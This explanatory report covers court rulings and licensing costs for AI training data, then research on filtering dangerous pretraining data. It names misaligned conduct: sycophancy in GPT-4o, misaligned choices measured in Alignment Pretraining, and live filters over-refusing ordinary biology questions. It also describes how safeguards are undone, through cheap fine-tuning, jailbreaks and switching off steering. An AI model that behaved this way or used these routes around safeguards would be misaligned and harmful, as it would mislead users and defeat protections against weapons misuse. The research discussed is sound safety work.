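In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine well-known songs and that this counted as copying. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court held that the EU exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it covers copies made to analyse a text, not a lasting copy inside the model. It also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, though users had written the prompts. The judgment was open to appeal.

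A week earlier, the High Court in London had come close to the opposite conclusion in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty's main claim was that Stability AI had copied its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, but it dropped this claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" brought into the country. The judge disagreed because the model did not store the photographs, but she found that some images with a version of Getty's watermark infringed its trade marks. She later allowed Getty to appeal the copyright ruling.

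The two rulings differ partly because GEMA could show that ChatGPT reproduced whole verses, while Getty's remaining claim didn't depend on showing that the model had memorised particular photographs. The Munich ruling gives developers a reason to prevent memorisation even of text they acquired lawfully, as the Apertus team did by hiding some tokens from its models. The London case shows that where a model is trained can matter as much as where its data came from.

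In 2025 a court in Budapest referred *Like Company v. Google* to the EU's Court of Justice, whose ruling would give all EU courts a common answer. A Hungarian publisher had complained that Google's chatbot repeated much of one of the publisher's news articles. The Hungarian judges asked whether training involves copying, whether the exception for data mining covers it, and whether Google is liable for an answer prompted by a user's question.

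### What a licence costs

Most AI licences are confidential, and the figures that have become public come mainly from press reports:

- In November 2024 HarperCollins offered authors a three-year licence at $5,000 per book, half for the author. Bloomberg identified the buyer as Microsoft.
- In 2024 the Wall Street Journal valued News Corp's agreement with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years.
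- Reuters put Google's 2024 agreement with Reddit at about $60 million a year.
- Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year.

At HarperCollins's price, licences for the 482,460 books in the Bartz settlement would have cost $2.4 billion, $900 million more than Anthropic is paying. A licence permits future use, while the settlement only ends claims about the past. Still, a company that compared only these two costs would have little reason to ask permission first.

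If buying and scanning a print book cost $20, the same 482,460 books would cost under $10 million. Pirating them would be cheaper on average only if the chance of having to pay $3,109 per book were below about 0.6 percent (20/3,109). After *Bartz*, a company that can find a book in a shop has good financial reasons to buy it and very little reason to license it. The author earns the normal royalty if the company buys a new copy and nothing if it buys a used one.

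That route works only for things people can buy and own. A newspaper's digital archive or a scientific database usually comes with a contract that can forbid training, so a developer that wants the material has to negotiate or take it without permission. The highest reported prices are for news and online discussions, which suggests those sellers have more bargaining power.

Rights holders argue that developers pay for chips and engineers and should also pay for text. Kupferschmid (2026) makes this case in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, and counts more than 100 copyright suits against AI companies. In a brief in the Ross case, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity adds that unlicensed copying destroys an existing market. The agreements with Reddit and News Corp support this, since nobody would pay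 for text they could always get free.

Developers answer that a model learns patterns from text and does not republish it, and that no company could negotiate with the owners of millions of books, many of whom are unknown or dead. Ross told the appeals court that its use of the headnotes had "radically promoted scientific progress", according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026) reported that Ross later argued that fair use for AI training was vital to national security. The argument about negotiation is the strongest of these for old books and personal websites, but it was weak for Ross, which needed consent only from Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters said it had refused Ross a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*.

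That refusal shows a limit of the rights holders' case. An owner that competes with a developer may refuse to sell at any price, and if it is the only seller, the market is of little use to a start-up. Ross could have paid its own lawyers to write the questions, which would have been slower and more expensive but legal.

Licences also favour the largest companies. The settlement came to about 12 percent of the $13 billion that Anthropic raised in the month of the announcement. Ross closed in 2021, saying it could not afford to keep fighting the lawsuit. A university group can't pay $20 million a year for one newspaper, so it has to rely on openly licensed text or fair use. Collective licences, in which one organisation sells rights on behalf of many authors, would reduce the cost of negotiation but not necessarily the price.

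Under the Third Circuit's approach, each licence also affects companies that have not signed one, because it is evidence of a licensing market. Other publishers can use OpenAI's payments to News Corp, for example, against a developer that pays nothing. Developers therefore have some reason to describe their agreements as payment for access or for displaying articles, and publishers have reason to insist on the word "training".

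### Whether records help or hurt

Anthropic's own files made the company easier to sue. A class action needs a way to identify its members, and Alsup noted that lawyers could use the metadata, such as book numbers, to match pirated files to copyright registrations. If the text had been disorganised and untitled, compiling the list of 482,460 works would have been much harder. Internal messages can also be evidence that staff knew a source was illegal, which raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work.

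But records are also the best evidence for a company that behaved lawfully. Authors who sue have to show that the company copied their books, and the company then has to prove fair use. Anthropic's defence of its scans depended on showing that it had bought the paper copies. A developer that bought its books but kept no receipts might struggle to prove the purchases.

The incentive to keep records therefore depends on what they would show. A company that buys or licenses its text should want detailed records, while one with a pirated collection may be tempted to delete both the files and the evidence. Deletion is risky once the company can foresee a lawsuit, because courts can punish the destruction of evidence, and it can also draw attention. OpenAI deleted two collections of books downloaded from LibGen before anyone sued it, and in November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to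 hand over internal messages about why. OpenAI said it would appeal.

The disclosure laws in California and the EU do little to change this, because they require only general descriptions. A company can comply without creating the list of titles that a plaintiff would want. A rule that reduced damages for developers with complete purchase records would give them a reason to keep such a list. At present, the main benefit of knowing where each file came from is that a developer can delete the pirated copies after a ruling and keep the scans of purchased books. A developer that has merged them into a single collection of plain text may have to discard both.

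## Removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

Anthropic's right to keep a book depended on where the copy came from, but a developer that wants to keep knowledge of weapons out of a model has to judge what each document contains, whether or not the publisher gave permission to use it.

### How a content filter works

A classifier first scores every document in the pretraining data for how likely it is to help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer removes the documents that score above a threshold it has chosen, then trains a model on the rest, usually with extra harmless documents to replace those removed.

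Developers filter dangerous material out of the data before training because the knowledge is hard to remove from a model afterwards. Post-training can teach a model to refuse questions about weapons, but the knowledge stays in the model, and a jailbreak or some further training can bring it out.

How much text a filter removes depends heavily on its threshold. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested several filters on the higher-quality text they saved for the end of pretraining. Filtering with only a list of suspicious words removed 9.4 percent of the documents. Using a classifier to review the documents the list had flagged reduced this to 5.0 percent at a very cautious threshold and 2.0 percent at a looser one. Stricter settings remove more dangerous pages, but also more harmless ones, such as lecture notes on infectious disease.

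### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic compared several classifiers in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). They had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had Claude write some. Claude wrote harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version without safeguards wrote harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons.

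Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of harmful content, classified these documents most accurately. It was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the team used a much smaller model that was nearly as accurate. They also tried adding Sonnet as a second step, but the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions. The synthetic documents may differ too much from real web pages to predict how well a filter will work on those pages.

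With the best filter, the model's accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on general exam questions, code and prose did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model knew little about weapons, so the experiment is better evidence that filtering can preserve other abilities than that it can make a capable model safe. The team left open whether further training would restore the lost knowledge.

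Anthropic has since disclosed little about how it filters the training data for its products. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions filtering this data with methods "including deduplication and classification" but not what the classifiers look for. The company's list of protections against chemical and biological weapons includes classifiers that screen live conversations, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence, rapid responses to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model, but not pretraining filters. Anthropic also treats Opus 5, as a precaution, as able to help people with basic scientific training make known weapons, so it does not assume that filtering removed this ability.

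Live classifiers, unlike pretraining filters, can be left off. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that contractor chats ran without the filters for 11 months.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. Their full filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for words such as "pathogen", from a list that a language model had drawn up using 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these words stayed in.
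2. A small classifier read the others and removed those that scored above the threshold.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list caught, which was 8.4 percent of the main pretraining collection. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP's biology questions. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent on the original test, so the team dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them. Guessing gives about 25 percent on both versions.

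| Filter | Biothreat questions, options shown | Biothreat questions, answers rated separately | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word list, with classifier at the end of pretraining | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

When the models rated each answer separately, those trained with the strictest filter did no better than guessing. That filter also lowered their general ability score by about half a point. Two filtered models beat the unfiltered one on general ability, but most of their gain came from a test of predicting the last word of a passage. There is no obvious reason why removing biology text would help with that, so the gain is probably due to chance.

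More importantly, filtering made it harder to restore dangerous knowledge by retraining, which matters for open-weight models because anyone can download and retrain them. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid a post-training safeguard.

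Filtering pretraining data can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues produced 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. A chatbot that can search the web may therefore find what its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could look the information up directly, so the model would add little. This argument is weaker if the person needs the model to explain what it finds.

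Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, did block answers drawn from the abstracts. But every defence failed when the team combined fine-tuning with a prompt that contained the answer.

### The price of undoing a filter

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such run of ten thousand steps costs only about $50 in computing time. Finding the right text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and real weapons instructions should be harder to assemble than these fairly harmless substitutes.

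Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which the missing data is easy to find. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of text, with and without viral proteins. The filter made the models worse at predictions about viral proteins and hardly affected their other predictions. The damage was greater in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, skill at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins improved only 36 percent as much with the filter as without it.

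But further training on the excluded sequences restored the performance lost to filtering for about $80 or less, even in the largest model. Most of that loss had also been in a single viral family, the retroviruses. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. That justification is weak when anyone can download the excluded data.

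### Toxic text that makes a model easier to correct

For some kinds of harm, leaving the bad text in may work better than removing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4, the cleaned web collection, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the proportion of 4chan from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 percentage points. An automated tool then rated the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100.

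| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10 percent 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

In steering, the developer finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies toxic text and shifts the model away from it during generation. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on little abusive text represents abuse poorly and mixes it with unrelated ideas, so steering away from toxicity disturbs those ideas too. In support of this, they found that simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from a model's internal activity when its training data included 4chan.

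Weak steering left the two models almost equally good at predicting ordinary text. Strong steering brought the 4chan model's toxicity down to 2.6 but made its predictions noticeably worse. The benefit of steering shrank once 4chan made up more than 10 percent of the training data, and Li and colleagues expect the best share to differ for other models. With strong steering, jailbreaks succeeded 38.5 percent of the time on the 4chan model and 46 percent on the clean one, but with only 200 prompts, the gap could be due to chance.

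Li and colleagues' findings conflict with *Deep Ignorance* less than the titles suggest. Before post-training, Li and colleagues' clean model was less toxic, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models knew less about biological threats. The results diverge only after post-training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because toxicity is a tendency, while weapons expertise is knowledge. A model can insult someone without knowing any rare facts, but it can't describe a laboratory method that it never learned and can't work out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

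This explanation is still a hypothesis, but one experiment supports it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the pretraining data and then trained the models to refuse medical questions. These models learned to refuse better than one pretrained with the medical text, so a model can sometimes learn to avoid a subject without extensive training on it.

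Steering works only while the developer applies it, so someone who downloads the 4chan model can switch the steering off and get a more toxic model than the clean one.

### Text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* tested a filter that removed most discussion of AI from the training data, along with fiction about sinister machines such as HAL 9000. Other text replaced the roughly 9 percent of data lost. With the filter, misaligned choices fell from 45 to 31 percent. The paper also tested adding documents about well-behaved AI, which reduced misaligned choices much more. On questions that the added documents did not cover, the rate was 40 percent for the ordinary model, 22 percent with the filter and 6 percent with the added documents.

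One result resembles that of Li and colleagues. After identical post-training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model, but the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose them least often. All these figures come from questions with two possible answers, which may be weak evidence of how a model would act in a long task.

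Adding text has not worked as well against dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about biological threats, and the models' scores on the biothreat questions often went up. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Costs to biology and medicine

Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harms a model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. In their main experiment, Rathi and Radford tried to limit this kind of damage. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show real weapons skills, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology.

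"Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering" reports an experiment that removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. A model can then still learn from most of a biology article that has one paragraph on treating patients. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens did less harm to biology than removing documents. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on medical entrance and licensing exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering was more effective in larger models. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered model's predictions of medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, and the largest document-filtered model's with about 1/30.

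The experiment also shows how a badly drawn boundary could make a general assistant less useful by removing its knowledge of medicine. *BioTIER* (2026) proposes three categories to avoid this. Developers would exclude only a very small set of topics related to catastrophes from training, limit other research that could be misused to models for approved scientists, and leave ordinary biology open to everyone.

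Live filters also have drawbacks. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions made Fable 5 hand conversations to an older model. But Anthropic can quickly loosen a live filter or exempt a vaccine laboratory from it, whereas reversing a pretraining filter requires more training. As a compromise, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that keep their models' weights private could train on filtered text and give trusted users' models access to a database of the missing material, since filtered models can use information in a prompt.

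### Content and source

A rule about sources can't replace a content filter. An openly licensed virology paper meets even the Common Pile's strict standard but could still contain a dangerous method, while a newspaper that blocks GPTBot may publish nothing dangerous. Permitted data can also cause other harms. Some public-domain books contain prejudice, and users' ratings encouraged flattery in GPT-4o.

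A newspaper's opt-out doesn't cover blogs that repost its articles, but a good content filter would catch a dangerous article on any site. Because the filter judges only the text, it would give the same score to a pirated copy of a novel as to a purchased one.

Researchers sometimes use the source of data as a proxy for its content. Li and colleagues treated everything from 4chan as toxic and everything from C4 as clean, which is roughly true but wrong for some pages. Maiwald and colleagues' proxy was more reliable because the database they used labels each protein with the organism it comes from, and that label describes the content much better than a web address usually does.

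A developer therefore needs both checks, but each can interfere with the other's purpose. When medical sites opt out of crawling, a model may lose health advice that the developer's safety team wanted to keep. A weapons filter may discard papers that the company paid to license.

### Tracing a bad document

Even a careful filter misses some documents, and a large model may learn from just a few of them. If testers find dangerous knowledge in a model, the developer will want to identify the documents it came from.

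*Bergson* (2026) describes software that estimates how much each training token contributed to a particular ability. In one test, its developers fine-tuned a strictly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model on 130 million tokens, most of them related to biological threats, and ranked the tokens by their effect on the model's answers to the biosecurity questions. Removing tokens chosen by this ranking raised the model's error on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when tokens were removed at random.

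Once the ranking has identified a passage, provenance records would let the developer act on it. If each document carries its web address, collection date and licence, the developer can inspect other pages from the same site and find out which other models trained on them. It can then remove the pages before the next training run and check whether its filter missed one odd document or a whole type of website. If the developer has merged all the documents into plain text without these records, it can search for exact copies of the passage but may never learn where they came from.

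*Bergson*'s test was an easy case because the researchers had chosen the dangerous text themselves, and 130 million tokens is tiny compared with the trillions used to pretrain a commercial model. Finding the passage also does not remove the knowledge from a finished model.

Detailed records can also conflict with users' privacy. Anthropic separates chats from users' IDs, which protects their privacy but would make it harder to find the rest of the chats from someone who had planted harmful examples on purpose.
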